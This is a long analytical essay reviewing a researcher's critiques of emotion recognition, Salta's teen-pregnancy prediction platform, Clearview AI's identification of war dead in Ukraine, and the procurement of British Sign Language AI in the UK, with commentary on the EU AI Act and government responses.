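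Engineers can work on bias, but accuracy wouldn't answer the third objection. Hagerty and Albert asked whether people would want "such intimate surveillance" even if a machine could read everyone's inner feelings. They quoted the AI researcher Deborah Raji, who observed that a facial recognition system can hurt people by failing, and that one that works perfectly is easy to use against a community.

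The usual counterexample is software that helps autistic people interpret other people's expressions. Hagerty told Tech Monitor that without democratic deliberation, such benefits become "an excuse for wider implementation". Later in 2021, she said in the Goethe-Institut's *Emotion Recognition Technologies* that some uses, "possibly all uses", should be banned as incompatible with human rights. In the same interview, Rubinov wanted very careful management or an indefinite pause.

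A total ban is hard to justify on Hagerty's own grounds. Emojify used emotion recognition, but its visitors chose to take part, it kept no images, and nobody's job depended on the result. Her third objection is strongest where people cannot refuse or where someone with power over them acts on the reading, and European law bans the technology in roughly those situations.

Since February 2025 the European Union's AI Act has banned the use of AI to infer people's emotions from biometric data in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The legislators cited doubts about the science and the imbalance of power between employers and workers or schools and pupils. Elsewhere the technology is legal but counts as high-risk, and organisations that use it must normally tell the people concerned, though police need not do so when the law permits its use against crime. The ban does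 not cover software that infers a worker's mood from the wording of an email, because text is not biometric data.

The Act therefore protects the job applicant whom Hagerty and Albert imagined at the start of their essay, but not the traveller whose face a border system classifies as deceptive. The medical exception also matters, because the tools described in *Investigating the Impact of Facial Expression Recognition in Healthcare* are meant to detect depression, anxiety, autism and pain from facial expressions, and an error could affect a diagnosis. In *Algorithmic Expectations*, a description of a research stay in July 2024, Hagerty doubted that the Act would adequately protect fundamental rights and noted the criticism that it considers harm to individuals but largely ignores harm to society. She did not discuss its rules on emotion recognition there.

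Some companies had begun withdrawing emotion recognition before the law required it. In 2022 Microsoft announced that it would remove the feature from its facial analysis service, citing the lack of scientific agreement on what emotions are. Research continues, however. Biometric Update's *UK project uses supercomputers, synthetic data to improve emotion recognition* reports that the British government has given a team at Goldsmiths, University of London, free computing time to test a new system on supercomputers that include Cambridge's. Kerry McInerney of the Leverhulme Centre takes a position close to Hagerty's. In *Hot take does AI know how you feel*, an episode of The Good Robot podcast, she calls tools that promise to read emotions from faces scientifically and politically suspect.

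### The Salta platform

In these years Hagerty also wrote about a project in Salta, a poor, largely rural province in northern Argentina. With the activist Florencia Aranda and the journalist Diego Jemio, she published *The Case of the Creepy Algorithm That ‘Predicted’ Teen Pregnancy* in Wired in 2022 and *Predictive puericulture in Argentina* in the history journal *BJHS Themes* in 2023.

In March 2018 the province's Ministry of Early Childhood and Microsoft presented the Plataforma Tecnológica de Intervención Social, or Technology Platform for Social Intervention, at a Microsoft event in Buenos Aires. They said it would predict which pupils would drop out of school and which girls would become pregnant. On 11 April the governor, Juan Manuel Urtubey, claimed on television that the technology could identify, five or six years in advance, the names and addresses of girls who were "86 per cent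 predestined to have a teenage pregnancy". Congress had begun hearings on legalising abortion that week. Urtubey opposed legalisation, and the television programme showed him on a split screen with a demonstration in favour of legalisation.

"Territorial agents" collected the data in 2016 and 2017, mainly in poor districts of the provincial capital. They went from house to house, interviewed residents, took photographs and recorded GPS positions. According to Wired, the system held data on 200,000 residents, including 12,000 girls and women aged 10 to 19. For each girl or woman, the ministry recorded age, ethnicity, country of origin, disability, neighbourhood, household size, whether the bathroom had hot water, whether the head of the household had dropped out of school, and whether she was or had been pregnant.

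Journalists found no questions about contraception, sex education or sexual violence, and no attempt to collect matching information on boys and men. The model could therefore link pregnancy to a girl's ethnicity or her family's bathroom, but not to whether she had been taught about contraception or raped. Salta's schools did not offer comprehensive sex education at the time, although a 2007 national law required it.

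The ministry used the records to look up individuals as well as to compile statistics. An official showed one journalist how to click on a house on a map and open the file of a pregnant sixteen-year-old, which listed her medical treatment, her schooling and the water she drank. Charities working in the area added information through a shared app. Each charity could see only its own records, but the government could see them all. Ana Pérez Declercq, the director of an observatory of violence against women, told Wired that families would find it hard to refuse because they relied on the same ministry for vaccinations and free milk.

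The AI Incident Database's *Incident 188* attributes the platform to Salta's city government, but the ministry was provincial. The entry also says that Microsoft built the platform. Hagerty and colleagues cite a World Wide Web Foundation report which found that the company supplied the basic technology.

### The errors in the model

The developers said their predictions were correct 98.2 percent of the time. In July 2018, the Applied Artificial Intelligence Laboratory at the University of Buenos Aires published a short technical review that largely refuted this claim.

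Its researchers found that the developers tested the model on data they had also used to train it. A model can do well on such a test by memorising the cases, so the score is little evidence of how it would perform on girls who were not in the data. The laboratory also considered the data biased. Families have obvious reasons to conceal a teenage pregnancy from a visiting official.

The last and most serious fault was that the data were unsuitable for predicting pregnancies five years ahead. The ministry had recorded whether a girl was or had been pregnant. To train a model to make such predictions, the developers would have needed records of girls from before they became pregnant and then five years of follow-up, which data collected in 2016 and 2017 could not provide by 2018. At best, the model found girls who resembled those who were or had been pregnant.

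Even a properly tested figure of 98.2 percent would need to be compared with the result of always predicting "no". If five girls in every hundred became pregnant, a program that always answered "no" would be right 95 percent of the time without identifying any of them. Urtubey did not explain his figure of 86 percent, which could have meant a particular girl's risk of pregnancy or the share of flagged girls who became pregnant. The province published no data on outcomes, and it is unclear whether it ever ended the programme.

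Officials defended the project by saying the province had a real problem and should use modern tools to address it. Salta has high rates of adolescent pregnancy and of deaths in childbirth. Urtubey said using the technology was simply good sense. The ministry said it wanted to follow individual cases and draw up a plan for each, and that it stored the data abroad in accordance with the law. Microsoft called the project one of the "pioneering cases" in the use of AI and data by public bodies and charities.

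The best argument for such a system comes from a 2016 promotional video about a related one, which Microsoft built with CONIN, a charity for malnourished children that also took part in the pregnancy project. That software flagged a boy with Down's syndrome and kidney disease whose mother had never asked for help. Poor families often miss out on services because they don't know about them, and a good outreach programme would look for these families. But the boy was already ill, and there were treatments to offer him. Officials never made clear what they would do for a healthy eleven-year-old predicted to become pregnant. Hagerty and colleagues record no answer from the province or Microsoft to the laboratory's criticisms.

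### Puericulture and the argument about eugenics

Hagerty and colleagues argue that the platform continued an old Argentine practice, although officials presented it as futuristic and many critics also treated it as new. They trace the practice to puericulture, a movement for the scientific rearing of healthy children that began in Paris, where the physician Adolphe Pinard worried about the falling French birth rate.

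Puericulture belonged to what historians call Latin eugenics. Eugenicists in Germany, Scandinavia and the United States emphasised heredity and sterilised people they considered unfit. Argentine eugenicists, influenced by Catholicism, mostly rejected sterilisation. They believed that parents could pass on traits acquired during life, and that a state could therefore improve the population by improving the conditions and conduct of mothers. This gave doctors and officials a reason to supervise women closely. State social workers searched crowded tenements for signs of disease, and doctors inspected the wet nurses of wealthy families. A 1934 proposal would have registered women's race, religion and fertility.

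The movement drew on a fear that Argentina was empty. The nineteenth-century liberal Juan Bautista Alberdi, who wanted European immigrants, wrote that "to govern is to populate", while the army killed or drove out Indigenous people on land that politicians called a desert. Hagerty and her co-authors trace eugenic thinking through to the last military dictatorship. Its agents murdered prisoners who had given birth in captivity and handed the babies to families allied with the military, believing that a Catholic home could redeem a subversive's child. The Abuelas were looking for these children, their grandchildren.

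The link to Salta is CONIN and its founder, Abel Albino, a paediatrician who opposes abortion, contraception and sex education. In July 2018 he told the Senate that Argentina was "dangerously empty". He had used Alberdi's phrase as the title of a book on sex education, and he has said that the country needs "people of quality". Carlos Abeleira, the minister in charge of the platform, also opposed legal abortion.

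Hagerty and colleagues describe the connection between puericulture and the platform as neither neatly causal nor merely metaphorical. For Albino, this description is fair and perhaps too cautious. He quotes the nineteenth-century slogan, applies it to births and runs a charity that monitors poor mothers, which amounts to inheriting the ideas directly. The link between Albino and the software is much weaker. Hagerty and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how far he was personally involved, whether the territorial agents worked for CONIN, or whether the system in the 2016 video was directly connected to the one that predicted pregnancy.

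Other explanations fit the evidence about as well. Overcrowding, poor sanitation and the schooling of the head of the household are standard measures of deprivation in the Argentine census, so a programmer could have chosen similar variables without any thought of eugenics, though that would not explain the use of ethnicity. Virginia Eubanks has shown that American agencies built comparable systems to score poor families, in a country with a different eugenic tradition. Puericulturists also wanted more births, whereas the ministry said it wanted to prevent some. Hagerty and her co-authors could answer that the movement also cared about which children were born and how their mothers behaved. But they rely on the historian Marisa Miranda's idea that eugenics is "viscous" and adapts to any science or political programme, and it is hard to say what would count against an argument based on so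 flexible a concept. Almost any scheme in which officials visit poor mothers would qualify as eugenic, including some that mothers welcome.

The feminist scholars Paz Peña and Joana Varon wrote that predicting pregnancies gave opponents of abortion "the perfect excuse" to declare abortion laws unnecessary. Urtubey may well have used the platform that way on television. Hagerty and her co-authors, who call this analysis astute, go further and read it as saying that the platform's makers designed it to counter the abortion bill. The dates also count against that claim. The ministry was collecting the data in 2016 and demonstrating the system to a journalist in September 2017, months before the hearings. Its designers may still have had the longer dispute over abortion in mind, but they can't have been responding to the 2018 debate.

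Design documents might settle how much the platform drew on CONIN's ideas. In 2018, the World Wide Web Foundation asked the ministry to publish a technical report and explain how it thought the model related to teenage pregnancy, but the ministry did neither. Hagerty has since made the historical claim more boldly. During her 2024 research stay, she was working on a book chapter about the platform, and she wrote in her outline that nineteenth-century ideologies "are encoded in our twenty-first century technologies".

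## Facial recognition of the war dead and sign language AI

Hagerty was an affiliate of the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy by 23 February 2023, when the centre publicised one of her articles in *Facial recognition technology on the battlefield* (2023). The centre still calls her an affiliate in an undated profile, while her publisher calls her an associate fellow of the university. Neither gives dates. She does not seem to have published anything new between October 2025 and late 2026.

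The profile mentions her interest in how communities "resist, refuse, and re-imagine technologies". At the centre, she has argued against using facial recognition to identify dead soldiers in Ukraine, and for Deaf people's right to advise public bodies not to use sign language AI.

### Naming dead soldiers in Ukraine

Clearview AI, a New York company, collects photographs of faces from the web and sells access to a search engine for them, mainly to police forces. An officer uploads a photograph of a face, and the software returns similar pictures and the pages they came from, which often include a name. Days after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, Clearview offered Ukraine free access. According to Tech Newsday's *Ukraine Deploys Clearview AI's Facial Recognition* (2022), the company had more than two billion images from VKontakte, a Russian social network, so it probably had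 pictures of many Russian soldiers. In Reuters' *Ukraine uses facial recognition to identify dead Russian soldiers, minister says* (2022), Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's minister of digital transformation, confirmed that the country was using the software to identify bodies and inform families.

In her Wired article *In Ukraine, Identifying the Dead Comes at a Human Rights Cost* (2023), Hagerty objects to using facial recognition to identify the war dead. She accepts that naming the dead is a duty, found in the Geneva Conventions and in much older customs of caring for the dead, but argues that facial recognition is an unproven way to carry it out. She adds that even if it were proven, it would be "too dangerous for the living", because its humanitarian use makes surveillance and automated weapons more acceptable.

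Clearview's chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, said the software worked regardless of damage to a dead person's face. Hagerty found little research to support him. One small study reported "promising" results even for decomposing faces, but ZME Science's *Ukraine is using AI facial recognition* cites a US Department of Energy report finding that decomposition makes the technology much less effective. Hagerty also interviewed Luis Fondebrider, who dug with Clyde Snow in Argentina as a student and later headed forensic services at the International Committee of the Red Cross. He told her that the technology "lacks scientific credibility" and that forensic specialists do not widely accept it.

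Ukrainian officials were more impressed. Leonid Tymchenko, quoted in TIME's *Ukraine's 'Secret Weapon' Against Russia Is a Controversial U.S. Tech Company*, said they had identified hundreds of Russians every day. The software could often produce names from grainy photographs of dead soldiers, some with closed eyes or partly burned faces, but someone would have to check the names against DNA or documents to know how many were right.

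The size of the database makes mistakes more likely. A forensic team usually compares a body with a limited number of families looking for someone, whereas Clearview compares a face with billions of photographs. If it wrongly matched one photograph in ten million, a search of two billion would still return 200 false matches.

Ton-That said that Clearview should not be the only source of identification. If officials use it only to suggest a name and then confirm that name another way, Fondebrider's objection is much weaker. DNA is more reliable, as Hagerty points out, but Ukrainian officials could hardly ask a soldier's mother for a sample before they knew who he was.

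### The families

Ukraine had political as well as humanitarian reasons for contacting families. The Star's *Complex questions as face recognition tech joins Ukraine war* (2022) reports that Ukraine wanted to get around Russia's control of information about the war. Fedorov said many families had claimed the remains, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview AI facial recognition being used to deliver news*. By April 2022 Ukraine had scanned more than 8,600 faces and contacted 582 families, sometimes with a photograph of the body. IAPP's *Ukraine's use of facial recognition to identify dead Russian soldiers could backfire* (2022) gives these figures and adds that some military analysts expected the messages to harden Russian support for the war.

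The blog post *Ukraine using ClearviewAI facial recognition to identify Russian war dead* quotes a press account of one such exchange. A stranger told a Russian mother that her son was dead and sent a picture of a man's body lying in the dirt. She replied that it wasn't him. The stranger then sent a picture of a gloved hand holding the man's military papers.

Hagerty feared that mistaken identifications would traumatise families, but this message would have been cruel even if it was correct. The Latin American forensic teams met relatives in person. Still, some Russian families may have had no other way to learn of a death, and Hagerty does not say how else Ukraine could have told them. Officials could have kept using the software to name the dead but stopped sending photographs, which would have met this objection.

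### Surveillance and weapons

Hagerty's main argument does not depend on how accurate facial recognition is. She quotes Fedorov, who said in an interview early in the war that "most of these use cases would not be public", then offered the identification of dead and captured Russians as a "sneak peek". She infers that Ukraine was publicising a humanitarian use while hiding more controversial ones. Clearview also gained from this publicity, since regulators in Italy, Australia, France and the UK had declared its database illegal and ordered it to delete their citizens' photographs.

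She was right that Ukraine used the software for much more than identifying the dead. *Seeing Through the Fog of War*, which summarizes early reporting by *The New York Times*, describes 200 accounts at five agencies, whose staff also identified prisoners of war and checked civilians travelling inside Ukraine. TIME reported that by late 2023, more than 1,500 officials at 18 agencies had access to the software and had identified over 230,000 Russian soldiers and officials.

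But much of this was public. When Clearview first offered its help, it suggested finding Russian operatives and reuniting refugees with their families. In Ukrinform's *Facial recognition tool helps Ukraine identify war criminals*, the border guard service announces that it has identified more than 10,000 people, including Russian soldiers and people who took children to Russia. Officials may well have kept other uses secret, but they were not embarrassed about surveillance in general.

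It is also doubtful that naming the dead led to the other uses. Ukraine would probably have looked for infiltrators at its checkpoints anyway, since an invaded country has strong reasons to do so. The link to weapons is even weaker. Hagerty notes that a drone or machine gun could use facial recognition to select a target, but she offers no evidence that anyone had used Clearview's software this way. Most battlefield weapons need to recognise a tank or a soldier but do not need the soldier's name.

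Her argument works better as a warning about the company's reputation. Bergengruen (2024), in *How Tech Giants Turned Ukraine Into an AI War Lab*, lists Clearview among the companies whose wartime tools raise questions about when such invasive technology is acceptable. The war has not ended Clearview's legal troubles. According to Burt (2026), in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*, the company was still fighting a fine from the British data protection regulator in October 2026, arguing that its software does not monitor behaviour and that an order to delete data could end its business.

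There is little public information about Clearview's use in Ukraine in 2025 and 2026. It is unclear whether Ukraine still uses it to identify the dead.

### How AI learns to sign badly

In September 2025 Hagerty returned to the question of who should decide whether to use a technology. *BSL is not for sale* (Hickman, Hagerty and Powell, 2025) examined how British public bodies buy AI that translates into British Sign Language (BSL). Louise Hickman is also at the Minderoo Centre, and Rose Powell is at Newcastle University. The paper capitalises "Deaf" when referring to people who belong to the signing minority.

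BSL is a full language with its own grammar, and the law in Great Britain has recognised it since 2022. The UK Government's *British Sign Language (BSL) fourth report 2026* (2026) cites an estimate of 151,000 users, 87,000 of them deaf. Hickman and colleagues describe the 87,000 as people whose first language is BSL, but that number is probably too high for first-language users. *AI and British Sign Language* (2025), by the deaf charity RNID, puts the number of people who use BSL as their main language at 21,000.

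A signer can place two people at different points in the air and move the sign for "give" from one to the other to show who gave and who received. Raised eyebrows can turn a statement into a question. A system that follows only the sequence of hand movements will miss both.

Hickman and colleagues argue that developers often train their systems on the wrong material. Much of it is video of interpreters, who work from English and try to be as clear and complete as possible, so they sign more deliberately than Deaf people do among themselves. Developers then label the signs with "glosses", single English words such as GIVE, which do not record who gave, who received or whether the signer was asking a question. Models originally built for English make this worse because they are designed for words that come one after another, while BSL uses the hands, face and body at the same time.

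These faults need not be permanent. Some researchers now train systems directly on video and written translations, without glosses. Video of Deaf people signing naturally also exists, but using it raises a problem of consent. Between 2008 and 2011, linguists filmed Deaf signers across the UK for the BSL Corpus, a research archive, and AI researchers have since used the recordings. The recordings are hard to anonymise because facial expressions are part of the language.

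### From a purchase to a harm

For Hickman and colleagues, the problem starts with procurement, the process by which a public body decides on, buys and monitors a product. Suppose a hospital wants BSL on its website. If nobody involved knows BSL, the contract may require a cheap, working avatar but set no standard for its signing. The supplier trains the system on whatever video is available. Hospital staff cannot tell that the result is poor, a patient misunderstands the instructions, and the hospital may have broken equality law. Someone could have prevented this at any stage, but most easily before the hospital signed the contract.

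They expect five kinds of harm:

- Inaccurate signing causes people to misunderstand important information.
- Hearing people come to mistake simplified signing for real BSL, which lowers the standing of the language.
- Deaf children who learn from poor systems miss the fluent signing they need to develop.
- Interpreters lose work and leave the profession.
- Deaf people lose trust in public services and stop using them.

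The danger to children is serious because early language deprivation can do lasting damage, but Hickman and colleagues write only of what could happen "if" services replaced fluent signers with AI, and do not identify any nursery or school that has done so. They are more specific about interpreters. A public body buys AI because interpreters are scarce, demand for interpreters falls, and more of them leave public service work. When the AI then fails in a difficult conversation, nobody is available to take over.

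That sequence depends on AI replacing live interpreting, which Hickman and colleagues say it cannot yet do reliably. They distinguish interpreting from translation, where someone can check and correct the material before release. Someone can fix an error in a recorded announcement, but an error in a conversation between a doctor and a patient may do harm before anyone notices. Relatedly, Kirby (2025) notes in *AI and sign language* that human interpreters are registered and follow a code.

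Suppliers are already blurring this distinction. On its sales page, *AI Sign Language Translator*, Signapse offers "real-time" BSL for video streams, signage and events. The service does not replace a two-way interpreter, but nobody can fully check live signing before the audience sees it. By the test Hickman and colleagues propose, live signing of this kind carries the risks of interpreting.

The setting is also an imperfect guide to the danger. RNID suggests that most people might accept train information from an avatar but not a cancer diagnosis. Hickman and colleagues give the example of ordering food in a café, which seems trivial unless the customer has a severe allergy.

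Their evidence comes from existing research and law. They did not test any systems, and provide no error rates or count of the public bodies that have bought one. They describe a demonstration to ministers and Deaf organisations at which the signing fell below basic standards, but do not name the company. Their example of developers asking Deaf people to judge an avatar's signs separately from its appearance relies on a 2021 paper and a European project that ended in 2023. The five harms are therefore reasonable predictions, but the evidence is not strong enough to call them "predictable", as the authors do.

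### The right to recommend no AI

Hickman and colleagues make eight recommendations. Public bodies should involve Deaf linguists in design and testing, require suppliers to disclose their training data, assess a system's likely effects with Deaf experts before buying it, and publish a yearly report on its performance. The government should issue guidance on buying BSL AI, pay for a national network of Deaf experts, and set up an independent watchdog with a Deaf majority. The other recommendations are to place Deaf advisers in the government's digital services and to consider suppliers' contributions to the Deaf community when judging bids.

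The most important proposal is to give Deaf people an explicit right to recommend "no AI deployment". An assessment would begin with the need, and could conclude that an interpreter or some other service would meet it better than AI. Before consulting anyone, a public body would have to write down which decisions Deaf participants could influence, who had the final say, and how it would explain rejecting their advice.

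Hickman and colleagues are inconsistent about how much power this involves. They also write that communities must have "genuine authority to halt or redirect procurement", but a public body that can reject advice as long as it gives reasons has not handed over that authority. By the test Hagerty took from Sherry Arnstein in 2021, only a veto would clearly give Deaf people power over the outcome.

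They call Deaf-led procurement a legal necessity, which overstates the law. The BSL Act requires certain government departments to report on their use of BSL in public communications, and the government's 2026 report confirms that arm's-length bodies are exempt. The Equality Act applies much more widely and requires public bodies to consider how their decisions affect disabled people. The equality regulator says this duty implicitly includes meaningful engagement with disabled people. That is a strong legal reason to consult Deaf people early, but it doesn't oblige a hospital to let them decide.

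The claim about cost is also hard to accept. Hickman and colleagues write that public bodies can follow the recommendations within existing budgets, yet they ask the government to fund both a national network and a watchdog, and they do not estimate the cost of either.

### The case for sign language AI

Kang (2025) points out in *The BDA is right to signal caution on AI and BSL* that there are too few interpreters to cover every interaction with a Deaf person. Sophie Kang works in sales and marketing for Sign Solutions, so she has a commercial interest, but she argues that AI will help only if signers contribute to its development. In an April 2025 discussion paper, the British Deaf Association, which represents BSL users, suggested that a massive increase in translated websites could be a great step forward for accessibility.

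The government's own figures support this argument. Its departments produced a record 198 new BSL communications in the year to April 2026, up from 140 the year before. That was still a tiny share of what they publish in English, and some translations of consultations came out weeks after the English version. Human translators are unlikely to cover every council and hospital website soon.

Hickman and colleagues reply that the shortage of interpreters partly results from policy. Some interpreters say they do not get enough work and blame inefficient booking systems, low public sector rates and restrictive rules on government support for disabled workers. Better pay and booking would probably help with medical appointments, but would do much less for the millions of web pages that nobody has paid to translate, where a mistake may also be easier to correct.

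Deaf people seem to have mixed views. *Nothing about us without us* (2025), an international survey of Deaf and hard-of-hearing people, found that respondents thought the technology could give them more access and independence. Many also worried about inaccurate translation, cultural erasure and research led by hearing people.

### The response

Robert Adam, chair of the British Deaf Association, and Joseph Murray, president of the World Federation of the Deaf, endorsed the recommendations of *BSL is not for sale* and wrote its foreword. The association had declared five months earlier that AI for BSL "cannot be stopped". That statement is compatible with a right to refuse the technology, since a hospital can decline to buy a product even if it cannot stop a company from making it.

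No supplier seems to have published a detailed reply to the findings, though About Access summarised them for accessibility specialists in *Call for Deaf-led approach to sign language AI procurement*. Staff at Signly, a company that provides BSL translations, reviewed drafts. Hickman and colleagues mention Signly's technology favourably, as a tool meant to help translators instead of replacing them.

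NUBSLI, the interpreters' union, has since made a similar argument about outsourcing. Its *Who owns our access?* (October 2026) calls access to BSL essential public infrastructure and criticises the growing role of large agencies and remote platforms.

The government has been noncommittal. In November 2025, a Cabinet Office minister who was asked whether procurement guidance covered AI for BSL referred only to a general manual on digital services, as recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025). Two months later another minister said, in Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2026), that the Government Digital Service "does not provide BSL expertise" and that public services should seek it from the BSL community. Hickman and colleagues had asked for permanent Deaf advisers within the Government Digital Service.

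Parallel Parliament's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2026) lists an £8.45 million public grant for SignGPT, a research project to build a generative model for sign language, with Deaf organisations taking part.

On 10 November 2026 Stephen Timms, a minister at the Department for Work and Pensions, said the recommendations were "under consideration". In the same answer, in UK Parliament's *Sign Language* (2026), he pointed to a public dialogue on AI and BSL that RNID is running with other deaf charities, partly with government money. Participants will learn about the technology from specialists, discuss where it would be appropriate, and make recommendations to the government and developers.

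RNID's *Groundbreaking public dialogue on AI and BSL begins* (2026) lists SignGPT among the dialogue's funders. SignGPT is a research project, not a company bidding for contracts, and several other bodies share the cost. Even so, people who are building the technology are helping to pay for a discussion of whether to use it, and Hickman and colleagues had warned that financial ties could compromise the independence of community organisations. The dialogue was still open to new participants in September, according to RNID's *BSL signers invited to take part in groundbreaking AI project* (2026).
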